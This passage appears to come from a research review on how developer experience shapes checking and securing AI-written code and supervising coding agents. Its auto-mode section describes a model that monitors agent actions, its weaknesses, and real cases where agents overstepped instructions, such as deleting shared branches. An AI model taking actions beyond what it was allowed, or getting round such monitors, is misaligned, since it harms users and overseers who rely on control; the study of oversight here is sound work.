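One of the functions returns the items that two lists share, each listed once. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the answer is 1. The incorrect assertion kept the duplicate from the first list, so it gave the answer as 1, 1. It looked plausible and would have worked for lists without repeats. Only 10% of the participants who saw it recognized it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

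Participants who caught a bad assertion spent 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted one. The AI's explanations did not help overall. Participants made less accurate judgements when an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions than when it was complete, yet they felt more confident with an incomplete explanation than with none.

Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that general programming experience, Python skill, practice writing assertions or use of AI predicted accuracy. Most participants had between one and ten years' experience and judged only about ten items each, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. It also included few people with the long experience that was associated with careful reading in Bangladesh.

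In a follow-up, ten developers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. When they relied at least partly on a feeling that something looked right or wrong, they gave the wrong answer in 7 of 12 cases. Many instead tried to think of an input that would make the assertion fail, but usually only after they had become suspicious. Reviewers could start by looking for such an input in every piece of code, as an attacker does, but they would spend more time on code that turns out to be fine.

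### What a review with this accuracy achieves

Suppose that an AI writes 100 assertions, of which 10 are wrong, and one programmer reviews them with the accuracy that Kaufman and Murali measured. The programmer accepts 74% of the 90 good ones and 51% of the 10 bad ones:

0.74 × 90 ≈ 67 good assertions accepted

0.51 × 10 ≈ 5 bad assertions accepted

About 5 of the 72 accepted assertions are bad, so the review lowers the share of bad ones from 10% to about 7%. It removes half of the bad assertions, but also 23 good ones.

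Which of these figures matters depends on what the programmer does with the rejected assertions. If the programmer drops them, half of the bad assertions are gone. If the programmer asks the AI for replacements, which turn out to be of the same quality, and reviews them the same way until 100 have passed, about 7 of those 100 will be bad. The second case is closer to how people build software, because they still need a feature after rejecting the code for it.

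Review multiplies the odds that an assertion is bad by about 0.69 (0.51 ÷ 0.74), however common bad assertions were to begin with.

| Bad assertions among 100 | Share bad after review | Assertions rejected | Rejected assertions that were really bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41% | 37.5 | 24.5 |
| 10 | 7.1% | 28.3 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 0.7% | 26.2 | 0.5 |

The last row shows what may happen as AI makes fewer mistakes. The reviewer still objects to about a quarter of the assertions, but only about one objection in fifty is justified. A reviewer whose objections are wrong that often may reasonably conclude that reviewing is a waste of time.

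These figures assume that reviewers are as accurate when 10% or 1% of the assertions are bad as they were when half were. This is probably too generous, since people who rarely see a fault may stop looking for one. The figures also assume that all bad assertions are equally hard to spot, which the example with the two lists contradicts. This second assumption matters if another programmer reviews what the first accepted. If the two made their mistakes independently, the share of bad assertions among those both accepted would fall to 5%, and the pair would reject 41 of the 90 good ones. The second review would remove fewer bad assertions if the same plausible error fooled both programmers.

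Security review is harder than the task in this experiment. The participants judged one line at a time, with a correct function beside it and a specific question to answer. Someone who reviews an agent's work may have to read thousands of lines without knowing whether they contain a fault or where it might be.

### Engineers who look for security flaws

*From Preventive to Reactive* came closer to ordinary security review. It interviewed 15 software engineers about their work, then observed 14 of them using Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI. Each engineer chose one of three tasks: building a web page where users update their profiles, setting up a new project, or repairing a program that mixed up different users' files. None of the instructions mentioned security.

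Only two of the 14 engineers caught a security problem that the task had not pointed out. One of them, who had built the profile page, saw immediately that the AI's code took the user's identity from the request instead of from the login, so anyone could change another person's profile by sending that person's number. This is nearly the same flaw as the salon's. None of the five other engineers who worked on the same task caught an unstated security problem. The engineer who noticed the flaw had at most two years of professional experience, less than several of the engineers who missed such problems.

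After the AI had finished, the other engineer asked it whether any security concerns remained. It warned of attacks that overload a server, which he had not thought of. A novice could easily copy this habit, but one success is little evidence that it works. In the replay experiment by Deng, Fan and Meng, asking the agent to review its own changes barely reduced the number of flaws. A question about security may work better because it tells the agent what to look for.

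The interviews suggest why the rest missed so much. An engineer who writes a profile page by hand has to decide where the user's identity comes from. An agent makes that decision before the engineer sees the code, so the engineer has to look for security problems in review. There, security competes with deadlines for attention, and engineers consider it less consistently. One engineer said he had become "lazy with AI tools" and no longer read line by line. Several said they reviewed code less strictly if it was for internal or experimental use.

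Most of the engineers overlooked security even though they had talked about it beforehand, which should have made them more alert. But nothing depended on the code, so they may have checked it less carefully than they would at work. One engineer was satisfied with his result but said he would not accept it in his real job. The study therefore does not measure how often engineers miss faults in professional work. It also cannot show the effect of long experience, because all the engineers had between one and five years. Within that range, the researchers attribute noticing faults to specific security knowledge and a habit of checking rather than to seniority.

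*From Preventive to Reactive* describes an experiment in which Serafini and colleagues altered ChatGPT's answers to include insecure code. Developers often trusted the answers, including advice to protect passwords with MD5, an outdated scrambling method. Warnings and security guidelines reduced the use of such code. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe it was secure. Jost and colleagues note that participants with security experience were less likely to trust and copy the assistant's output.

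Years of programming experience are therefore a poor predictor of who will notice a security flaw, at least among people in their first decade of work. Security experience seems to be a better predictor, though the evidence comes from few studies. The invented example assumed that an expert misses flaws half as often as a novice. That may be reasonable for a security specialist, but an ordinary programmer with five years' experience could miss flaws at a rate much closer to the novice's.

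### Who understands the finished code

A user who missed a flaw at first may have to find it later, after a customer complains. Finding it then requires some understanding of how the software fits together. Latif and colleagues watched 14 developers build a small web application in 45 to 60 minutes with their own AI tools. Partway through, the researchers asked each one to explain, repair or change part of it.

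Developers who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file. Two others had typed almost no code but were just as fast, because their teams gave the agent a shared set of instructions that made it arrange every project the same way. Another had deliberately read the name of every function the AI wrote. Three developers who had done none of this could not find the right place.

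Latif and colleagues conclude that understanding depended on whether developers had written the code, read it deliberately or shared its conventions, not on their seniority. An intern who had written the critical code did as well as anyone, but all three developers who got lost were juniors. Seniority may still matter indirectly, if senior developers are more likely to write the important parts themselves or to have a team with good conventions. The study had only fourteen participants, too few to settle this.

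The shared instructions let people understand code they did not write, and a company could give them to a junior developer on the first day. Recognizing a project's layout helps developers find the access check faster, but they must still know that there should be one.

### Whether using AI builds the skill to check it

If people learn to check code through practice, AI could help them learn by explaining code, or hinder them by doing the work they would have learned from. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomized experiment with 52 developers. Anthropic, which supported the work, describes them as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. All had used Python for over a year, but none had used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once.

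The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio. The first was to write a timer that prints a message every second while other parts of the program run. The second was to fetch a set of records and handle any that were missing. Half of the developers had access to a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could write the complete solution on request. The others had only the instructions and web search. All the developers knew that a quiz would follow, but they were told to work as fast as possible. The quiz had 14 questions on the concepts they had just used, and they could not use AI to answer them.

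The group with AI scored 50% on average, and the group without it scored 67%. The difference was about three quarters of a standard deviation, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred if AI had no effect. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. However, all 26 people with AI completed the second task in time, while four of the 26 without it did not.

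The gap was largest on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code and why. These questions test the skill closest to the one a reviewer needs. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the developers without AI learned from their own mistakes. The median developer in that group ran into three errors and had to resolve them, compared with one in the AI group. The gap was smallest on questions that asked what a piece of code does, presumably because both groups had spent time reading code.

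The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Experienced programmers learning an unfamiliar tool may therefore be affected too, although the subgroups were small and the least experienced had only four people.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| Way of using the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
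|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the second task | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

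The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the developers without AI. The 12 in the last three averaged 33%. Retyping the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the score, so the benefit seems to come from thinking about the code rather than typing it. But people chose their own way of working, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more capable to begin with. The groups are also tiny. The habits in the first three rows are worth testing, but this comparison does not establish that a delegator would have scored 69% by asking more questions.

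Shen and Tamkin measured how much people learned about something new in a single session, so their study also cannot show whether AI erodes skills people already have. The quiz came right after the task, and the AI group might have caught up within a week if their jobs had required Trio. Shen and Tamkin expect people to understand even less when they use an agent instead of a chat assistant, because agents require less participation, but they did not test an agent. The quiz did not ask anyone to find a security flaw.

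Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, analysed 621 diary entries by 207 students at Karlstad University in Sweden, who spent eight weeks building applications in teams. Some students pasted in AI-written code that worked but that they did not understand, then struggled when they had to change it later in the project. One wrote that even the simplest syntax was then hard to follow. Ahmad describes a feedback loop in which students turn to AI because they lack knowledge, accept what it gives them, and so fail to gain the knowledge they would need to check it.

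The diaries make the loop plausible but do not measure it. Ahmad had no comparison group without AI and did not test the students' skills at the beginning and end. The survey in Bangladesh has the same limitation. In it, 93.1% of respondents said that AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not explain afterwards, but only 28.4% felt that their skills were eroding.

Other students in Ahmad's study used AI to understand more, asking it to explain errors and unfamiliar functions. One rewrote the AI's code and made sure it was clear before adding it. The high scorers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had similar habits, and they took 22 to 24 minutes, compared with 19.5 for those who had the AI write everything. A developer who will have to maintain the code for years may find the extra minutes worthwhile. The salon owner only wants a booking site, and she can use an agent every day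 for a year without needing to ask how the code works.

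## Experiments comparing code by developers of different experience

A developer who doesn't ask for secure code can still fix the flaws in review, and a careless reviewer may happen to get secure code from the AI. Experiments that grade the finished program measure the combined effect of prompting, review and any code the developer wrote by hand. Glas and colleagues express the common expectation that experienced developers can spot insecure AI code, while novices may lack the skill or confidence to judge it.

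To test this properly, researchers would have to compare less and more experienced developers, each with and without AI. Suppose that a program can earn up to 5 points for security and that, without AI, novices average 1 point and experts 3. With AI, novices reach 2.5 and experts 3.5. Everyone has improved, but the gap has shrunk from 2 points to 1, which is skill levelling. If the experts had reached 5 instead, the gap would have grown to 2.5. The quantity of interest is the change in the gap:

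change in gap = (experts with AI − novices with AI) − (experts without AI − novices without AI)

An experiment can find that AI helps on average, and that experience helps on average, without giving any information about this change.

### Two early experiments

In 2022, two university teams tested whether programmers write less secure code when they have an AI assistant. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people up to two hours for five short tasks, such as encrypting a message or adding a row to a database. Most were students at two American universities. The researchers gave 33 participants, chosen at random, access to codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that writes code from a prompt. The other 14 worked without AI, and everyone could search the web.

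On the database task, 12 of the 33 people with AI wrote code that was open to injection, compared with 1 of the 14 without it. On the encryption task, about half of the people with AI used an unsafe method, compared with about a fifth of those without it. People with AI wrote insecure answers more often on four of the five tasks, though the difference was statistically significant only on the database and encryption tasks. Yet on every task, they were more confident that their answers were secure.

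Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) reported a milder result in *Lost at C*. They gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. Half the students had an assistant that suggested the next few lines as they typed. It was based on code-cushman-001, a faster but less capable OpenAI model. Three of the researchers then read every program together without knowing which group it came from.

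The researchers concluded that the students with AI made severe security mistakes at a rate no more than 10% above that of students without it. The 10% is the largest increase they decided beforehand to tolerate, not one they measured. They then checked whether the data ruled out anything larger. Medical researchers do the same when they test whether a treatment has acceptable side effects.

Students in both groups struggled, and 19 of the 58 programs did not compile. In the assisted group, 63% of the mistakes were in code the students had written themselves and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted. One second-year student, who had written C before and taken an algorithms course, accepted a suggestion for printing an item on the list. The suggested code passed the basic tests, but a long enough item name would have overwritten other parts of the computer's memory.

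### Why the two results differ

The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Several of Perry and colleagues' tasks depended on a choice, such as which encryption method to use or whether to paste a visitor's input straight into a database command, and the model often chose badly. In C, programmers often make memory mistakes with or without help. Sandoval (2026), in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, writes that so many mistakes in both groups can hide a difference between them, and that the result could reverse for server-side web code. Perry and colleagues also found no large difference in security on their one C task, but this is weak support because their assistant kept answering in other languages and nobody copied its code directly.

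The assistants also encouraged different habits. Perry and colleagues' participants could copy a whole answer into their program, while the students who wrote in C received a few lines at a time and had two weeks to reconsider them.

Perry and colleagues graded each answer as secure, partly secure or insecure, while Sandoval and colleagues counted mistakes per line and per function. In the Sandoval study, students with an AI assistant wrote about 13% more code than those without one, so the same rate of mistakes per line would still have meant more mistakes in total.

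Perry and colleagues checked whether people's backgrounds predicted secure answers, though neither team set out to compare novices with experts. Those who had taken a security class did better on two of the five tasks: encryption and restricting a program to files in one folder. Years of programming mattered only on the folder task. People with security experience also copied less of the AI's output on some tasks. On the database task, for example, they copied 7% of its answers, compared with 25% for people without such experience.

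However, only 14 of the 47 participants had taken a security class, and only four of those were in the group without AI. That is far too few to tell whether the class mattered more or less when people had an assistant.

### Freelancers with free and paid Gemini

Jost and colleagues published a larger experiment in March 2026. They hired freelancers through the platform Upwork to finish a small website on which users register, log in and keep a list of links, and told everyone to pay attention to security. Of three groups of 53 developers, one had to work without AI, one could use only the free version of Google's Gemini, and one could use only the paid version, Gemini Advanced. Each developer received $60 and had two days to finish the work, which took about two and a half hours on average.

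Of the 159 websites, 138 worked. Two researchers checked each working site for five vulnerabilities and gave it a point for each one the developer had avoided.

| Share of working sites with the flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| Database injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting (a user can plant code that runs in other people's browsers) | 79% | 85% | 66% |
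| Cross-site request forgery (another site can trick a user's browser into sending requests) | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Poor checking of input | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| **Average score out of 5** | **1.81** | **2.07** | **2.26** |

Nearly half of paid Gemini's advantage came from password storage. Gemini made almost no difference to forged requests, which nearly every site allowed. Only four participants reported doing anything to prevent them, while 19 said they had protected the database against injection. Gemini therefore seems to have helped mainly with flaws that many developers already knew about.

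The differences between the three averages could be due to chance. If Gemini had no effect, a gap as large as the one between paid Gemini and no AI would arise about one time in 40 in a single comparison. Correcting for comparing several groups raises that to about one in 15, which doesn't meet the usual standard of one in 20. The result is therefore inconclusive rather than evidence that Gemini makes no difference.

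The sites that did not work complicate the comparison further. With paid Gemini, 50 of 53 developers finished a working site, compared with 41 of 53 with the free version. If the 12 who failed were weaker developers, leaving them out raised the free group's average. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, recommend grading security only for code that works, so that broken code does not distort the results. This is sensible when everyone has the same tools, but if the tool affects who finishes, the developers left in each group may no longer be equally skilled.

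### Years of programming

More experienced programmers wrote somewhat safer websites. Jost and colleagues used a regression to separate the influence of several factors, and found that each additional standard deviation of programming experience, about five years, multiplied the odds of avoiding a given flaw by 1.23. That figure comes from the paper's table of results. The text gives 1.43 in one place but describes the increase as 23% a few lines later, so 1.23 is the safer figure to use.

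An odds ratio of 1.23 is a modest effect. Developers without AI had a 36% chance of avoiding each flaw, after adjusting for their backgrounds. Five more years of programming experience would raise that chance to about 41%, and the expected score from 1.8 to 2.0 out of 5. Years of programming accounted for only about 4% of the variation in scores.

Jost and colleagues conclude that Gemini cannot fully replace programming experience, but their figures only weakly support this. The same table gives an odds ratio of 1.54 for paid Gemini compared with no AI, and about 1.51 (1.23 × 1.23) for two standard deviations of experience. On these estimates, paid Gemini had about the same effect as ten more years of programming. The Gemini estimate is less certain, with a plausible range from 1.06 to 2.25 before correction for multiple comparisons, so the true effect could be smaller or larger.

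Even without AI, it is unclear whether developers with more years of experience write more secure code. Jost and colleagues describe a programming study of 307 GitHub users by Acar and colleagues, in which security differed with years of experience. In Naiakshina and colleagues' experiment on password storage, years of Java experience had no significant effect.

### Whether Gemini changed the gap

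Security experience had no significant effect on the score overall. Jost and colleagues also compared people with and without it within each group. Among those using paid Gemini, people with security experience did worse on average, the opposite of what most people would expect.

| Average score out of 5 (number of people) | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security experience | 1.80 (20) | 2.12 (17) | 2.68 (19) |
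| Some security experience | 1.81 (27) | 2.04 (24) | 2.00 (31) |

Without AI, security experience made no difference to scores. With paid Gemini, people with no security experience scored 0.68 points higher than people with some. This would not be skill levelling in the usual sense, because the people with no experience were not behind without AI.

Jost and colleagues suggest that people with a security background may have been overconfident and paid less attention, while the others may have relied more on Gemini or asked it more pointed security questions. One participant said he trusted Gemini's code because he did not know enough about security to judge it. Such reliance could have raised the score if Gemini's advice was better than the developer's own ideas. But the researchers did not see the conversations with Gemini, so they could not check either explanation.

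The category of "security experience" was also broad, since a single course or spare-time project was enough to qualify. Of the 159 participants, only ten had worked at a security company and three had a degree in security, so the comparison provides little evidence about security specialists.

The split looks like evidence that AI helps people without security experience more, but the regression did not test this. In simplified form, the model was:

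log odds of avoiding a flaw = a + b × experience + c × AI

The letter b stands for the effect of experience and c for the effect of AI. Because b is a single number, the model assumes that experience has the same effect with AI as without it. To find out whether this is true, the researchers would have needed one more term, which statisticians call an interaction:

log odds of avoiding a flaw = a + b × experience + c × AI + d × (experience × AI)

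A positive d would mean that experience matters more with AI, and a negative d would mean that it matters less or could even be a disadvantage. Jost and colleagues left this term out for both programming and security experience.

For security experience, the published averages allow a rough check. Comparing paid Gemini with no AI,

change in gap = (2.00 − 2.68) − (1.81 − 1.80) = −0.69 points.

The paper also gives the variance of the scores in each cell, which is a measure of how much they differed from person to person. Dividing each variance by the number of people, adding the results and taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation:

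√(1.22/20 + 1.54/27 + 1.67/19 + 0.80/31) ≈ 0.48 points.

The 95% range for the change in the gap runs from about −1.6 to +0.3 points. Paid Gemini may have helped people without security experience much more than people with it, or it may have helped both groups equally. An experiment would need about 370 people with working sites in these two conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.69 points, and Jost and colleagues had 97.

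The paper reports one trend for programming experience across all three groups, so it doesn't show whether the extra years helped more with Gemini or without it.

These results also depend on participants' self-reports. The researchers excluded 30 participants who admitted using the wrong tools, but they could not check whether the others had followed the rules. If some people in the group without AI secretly used it, the experiment would understate Gemini's effect.

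### Professionals with and without Copilot

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment with 44 professional developers. Each wrote part of two Java programs, one with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and one without AI. The researchers varied the order and which program each developer wrote with Copilot, so that practice or tiredness would not favour either condition. The developers knew that the researchers would grade their code for security.

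The first program had to open an encrypted connection to a server. Every developer got it to work, taking an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without. The second had to count the unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox through a Google service that lets a program read the inbox without the user's password. Without Copilot, 10 of 22 developers finished a working version, compared with 20 of 22 with it.

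Developers with more programming experience were more likely to get the Gmail program to work, as were those who had used the Google service before. Copilot's benefit remained clear after Mousavi and colleagues accounted for these differences.

None of the programs in either condition was fully secure, so when Copilot doubled the number of working Gmail programs, it also doubled the number of working programs with flaws. A program that does not run cannot leak anyone's messages. When AI helps a developer finish a program that would otherwise have failed, it can therefore add to the total risk, even if the code is no worse than what other people write unaided.

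Nobody wrote a fully secure program, so the experiment could not show whether experienced developers were more likely to do so. Mousavi and colleagues also compared individual flaws. For example, 19 of 22 developers without Copilot and 18 of 22 with it allowed outdated versions of the encryption system in the first program. Developers who had used the relevant Java component before did this somewhat less often, but the difference could be due to chance.

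Java's defaults had a much more visible effect. The component checks by default that a server's certificate, a kind of digital identity card, comes from a trusted source. Only three of the 44 developers replaced this check with code that accepted any certificate. A program must also check that the name on the certificate matches the intended server, but developers had to add that check themselves. None did, so an attacker with a valid certificate for a different server could have intercepted the connection.

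Experience may help if it leads people to ask about security. Only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised the subject with Copilot, and both had rated their familiarity with security as high or very high. One asked Copilot to double-check its code, and Copilot then removed a setting that would have made the program trust every certificate. The other asked for a security review of the Gmail program and received useful recommendations, but stopped without acting on them.

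To see what the rest had missed, the researchers added a request for a security review to the end of 38 saved conversations. Copilot corrected the outdated encryption in 13 of 14 cases and added the name check to 42% of the programs that needed it, but it overlooked several flaws in the Gmail programs.

Most of the developers did not realize that their code was insecure. They rated two solutions each, 88 in total, and disagreed that they had solved the task securely in only 11 cases, eight without Copilot and three with it. Jost and colleagues also found developers slightly more confident with AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the security of their websites at 5.2 without AI and 5.5 with paid Gemini. Both differences are consistent with the overconfidence that Perry and colleagues found, but too small to confirm it. In Mousavi and colleagues' data, less experienced programmers judged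 the security of their own code less accurately, although this could also be due to chance.

Mousavi and colleagues summarize a more favourable result from Asare and colleagues, who studied 25 students and professionals and found that Copilot improved security on a complex problem but not on a simpler one. In Mousavi and colleagues' own experiment, Copilot also helped with the more complex of two programs, but it only made the program more likely to work, not more secure.

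### Agents and people who cannot program

The salon owner would not have qualified for any of these four experiments. Jost and colleagues required Python skills, Mousavi and colleagues required at least a year of Java, and Sandoval and colleagues recruited students of computer science and related subjects. Perry and colleagues excluded anyone who could not work out what a short piece of code would do. "Less experienced" in these experiments therefore means a junior programmer or a student, and the results could differ for someone who cannot read code.

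The tools are also out of date. The participants used assistants that suggested code or answered questions, and the Copilot in the most recent experiment used a model from 2024. Experience could matter less with an agent, because the user makes fewer decisions about the code, or it could matter more, because the user has to check more code at once.

*From Preventive to Reactive* comes closest to comparing developers of different experience using an AI agent, but it was small and had no comparison group working without AI. Only two engineers caught an unstated security problem. One had started work before AI tools spread, and the other while they were spreading. Engineers from both periods also missed such problems.

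*SWE-chat* (2026) studied developers' ordinary work with agents rather than running an experiment. Researchers ran an automated scanner on projects before and after each saved change. Vibe-coded changes introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for changes that a person and an agent made together and 0.12 for changes by people alone.

Less experienced people may be more likely to use AI coding tools in riskier ways. According to the survey *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), non-developers more often leave all the code to the AI, while professionals give it more context and go back and forth with it. All groups knew that AI-written code has limitations, but their ability to deal with these limitations varied with experience.

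Together, the two sources suggest that inexperience could lead to less secure code because beginners delegate more, and fully delegated code contains more flaws. But the scanner's figures compare ways of working, not developers. An expert may vibe-code a weekend project and write a payment system by hand, so part of the difference may come from the type of project. Scanners also overlook many missing access checks, so the real numbers are probably higher in all three categories, though not necessarily by the same amount.

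Other literature does not fill the gap. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* reviewed 144 sources on this question, of which 78% discussed novices or non-programmers and 53% discussed experts. The review recorded which audience each source addressed but reported no finding on how results differ between the two groups.

Egli and Balebako propose a common method for comparing code written by people, by AI and by both together. It uses identical instructions for everyone, runs all the code in the same environment and matches models with people at a suitable level of experience. They tried it on 13 exercises with existing human code and did not recruit developers, who they say are particularly hard to find.

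### What the experiments show about experience and AI together

Experience and AI both helped developers write working programs, but their effects on security were smaller and less consistent. In the Gmail task, Copilot helped many people succeed who would probably have failed without it, and experience also raised the chance of success. Taking a security class improved security on two of Perry and colleagues' five tasks, and five more years of programming were associated with a score about a quarter of a point higher, out of five, on Jost and colleagues' scale. In Mousavi and colleagues' experiment, no amount of experience was enough to produce a fully secure program.

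The experiments do not show whether AI narrows or widens the security gap between novices and experts. Perry et al., Jost et al. and Mousavi et al. all treated AI and background as separate influences in their regressions. The only published results that bear directly on the question are those for paid Gemini, split by security experience. They weakly suggest that AI helps less experienced developers more, but they are also consistent with no change in the gap.

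For now, the clearer consequence is that AI helps less experienced developers finish programs. A developer who previously gave up on the Gmail task can now complete it, but with the same flaws as a more experienced colleague. Lack of experience used to limit how many such flawed programs reached the public, and AI weakens that limit.

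## How novices and experienced users supervise coding agents

The developers in those experiments decided which of the AI's suggestions went into their programs. A coding agent also acts on the user's computer while it builds the software. These actions can do harm before anyone publishes the software and may leave no trace in the finished code, so users have to supervise the agent's actions as well as check its code.

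### Prompts, rules and interruptions

Suppose the salon owner asks her agent to delete the test bookings before the site opens. The agent prepares a command that deletes database records, then stops at a permission prompt. If the command would also delete real bookings, this is her last chance to prevent the loss, but the prompt shows her code she cannot read.

Users who tire of these questions can write an allow-rule, a standing instruction that lets a certain type of action run without approval. Some rules are narrow and cover only, for example, a program that tidies the layout of code, while others cover nearly everything. A rule that allows any Python program also lets the agent delete files and send data, because a Python program can do both. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written an allow-rule for commands, and many of these rules were very broad,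 according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts switched off.

Users can also let the agent run and interrupt it when they see a problem. This works well when the agent spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but a deletion that takes a second is done before the user can stop it.

### How automated review works

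A newer option is to have another AI model approve or block the agent's actions in the user's place. Claude Code's version is called auto mode, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains its original design. Actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files, run without review, and so do actions covered by a narrow allow-rule. The system ignores very broad allow-rules. Edits inside the project folder also skip review, because the user can inspect and reverse them later. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the reviewing model.

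This model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that a persuasive excuse cannot influence the decision. It also withholds the files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker could have hidden instructions in them. The model first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. If that decision is to block, the model reviews the action with more careful reasoning, which removes most of the false alarms. When an action is blocked, the agent tries to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user decides how to proceed.

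The reviewing model is supposed to interpret permission narrowly. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a project). The agent prepared to delete branches from the shared copy on the server. The reviewing model should block the deletion because the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

In Anthropic's tests, the review blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic recommends the system to people who would otherwise turn the prompts off, but advises against replacing careful human review with it where mistakes would have very serious consequences.

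### How supervision changes with tool experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from Claude Code to compare newer and more experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, it asks a question or the user stops it, typically about 45 seconds.

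Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy. People who approve every action rarely need to interrupt, while people who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32%). To do that, users have to know something the agent has overlooked, which supports the idea that experienced users direct their attention better.

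The same figures could also indicate complacency. The Decoder, a technology news site, observed that experienced users grant more freedom but do not intervene much more often. Even at the higher rate, users let 91 of every 100 turns run without interruption, and the records do not show whether anyone was watching. The extra interruptions also may not make up for the lost approvals, because users may interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety. Some stopped the agent because it was slow or because they had changed their minds.

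Anthropic offers other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the newcomers' caution came from that setting. People who stayed for 750 sessions may have been more willing to delegate from the start than people who gave up early.

In August 2026, after the study, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscriptions, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that later versions start in it on every plan. Many novices now never see the prompts that novices in the study approved by hand.

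### Careful reviewers who approve without looking

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found no sign that experienced users who give the agent more freedom are more careful in other ways. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent could access.

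Developers who said they reviewed code carefully were not much more careful about approving the agent's actions either. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, developers who inspected line-by-line lists of changes were less likely to approve destructive commands or requests to read secret files without looking closely.

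Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents supervised them less carefully. Of this group, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how long and how often people had used agents. The 65 developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm if it failed also reported less careful approval than the rest for six of the seven types of action. Expertise therefore doesn't reliably offset the higher stakes of expert work.

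The survey relies on people's own accounts of their habits. Approving a familiar command without studying it can be sensible, and some respondents may watch the agent closely after approving. Still, the results contradict the assumption that anyone who programs carefully will also supervise an agent carefully.

Repetition and deadlines probably explain some of this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. A third of those who answered the questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time, although 69% said they interrupted or redirected agents when necessary. One interviewee, describing a three-hour deadline for a piece of software, said, "I'm not going to read anything". The researchers did not compare survey responses by seniority, so it is unclear whether senior developers resist this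 pressure better.

### Expertise and successful sessions

Zoe Hitzig and colleagues at Anthropic studied users' expertise in the task at hand, rather than their experience with the tool, in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model read each session and rated the user on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them.

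The researchers also had a model judge whether each session had achieved the user's goal. They counted a success as verified only if the record contained hard evidence, such as passing tests, a saved change that matched the work, or the user's explicit confirmation. They then compared sessions that matched on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
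|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Failure with no code written after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

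"Trouble" includes errors, failed tests, repeated attempts and signs of frustration. Novices were much more likely to give up when they ran into it. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so working knowledge of the problem mattered more than mastery.

Experts also had the agent do more at a time. Each of their prompts set off about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. Part of this gap comes from the different work they do. After adjusting for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation and other factors, each step up the scale went with 9% more actions. There are four steps from novice to expert, so the adjusted difference is

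1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41,

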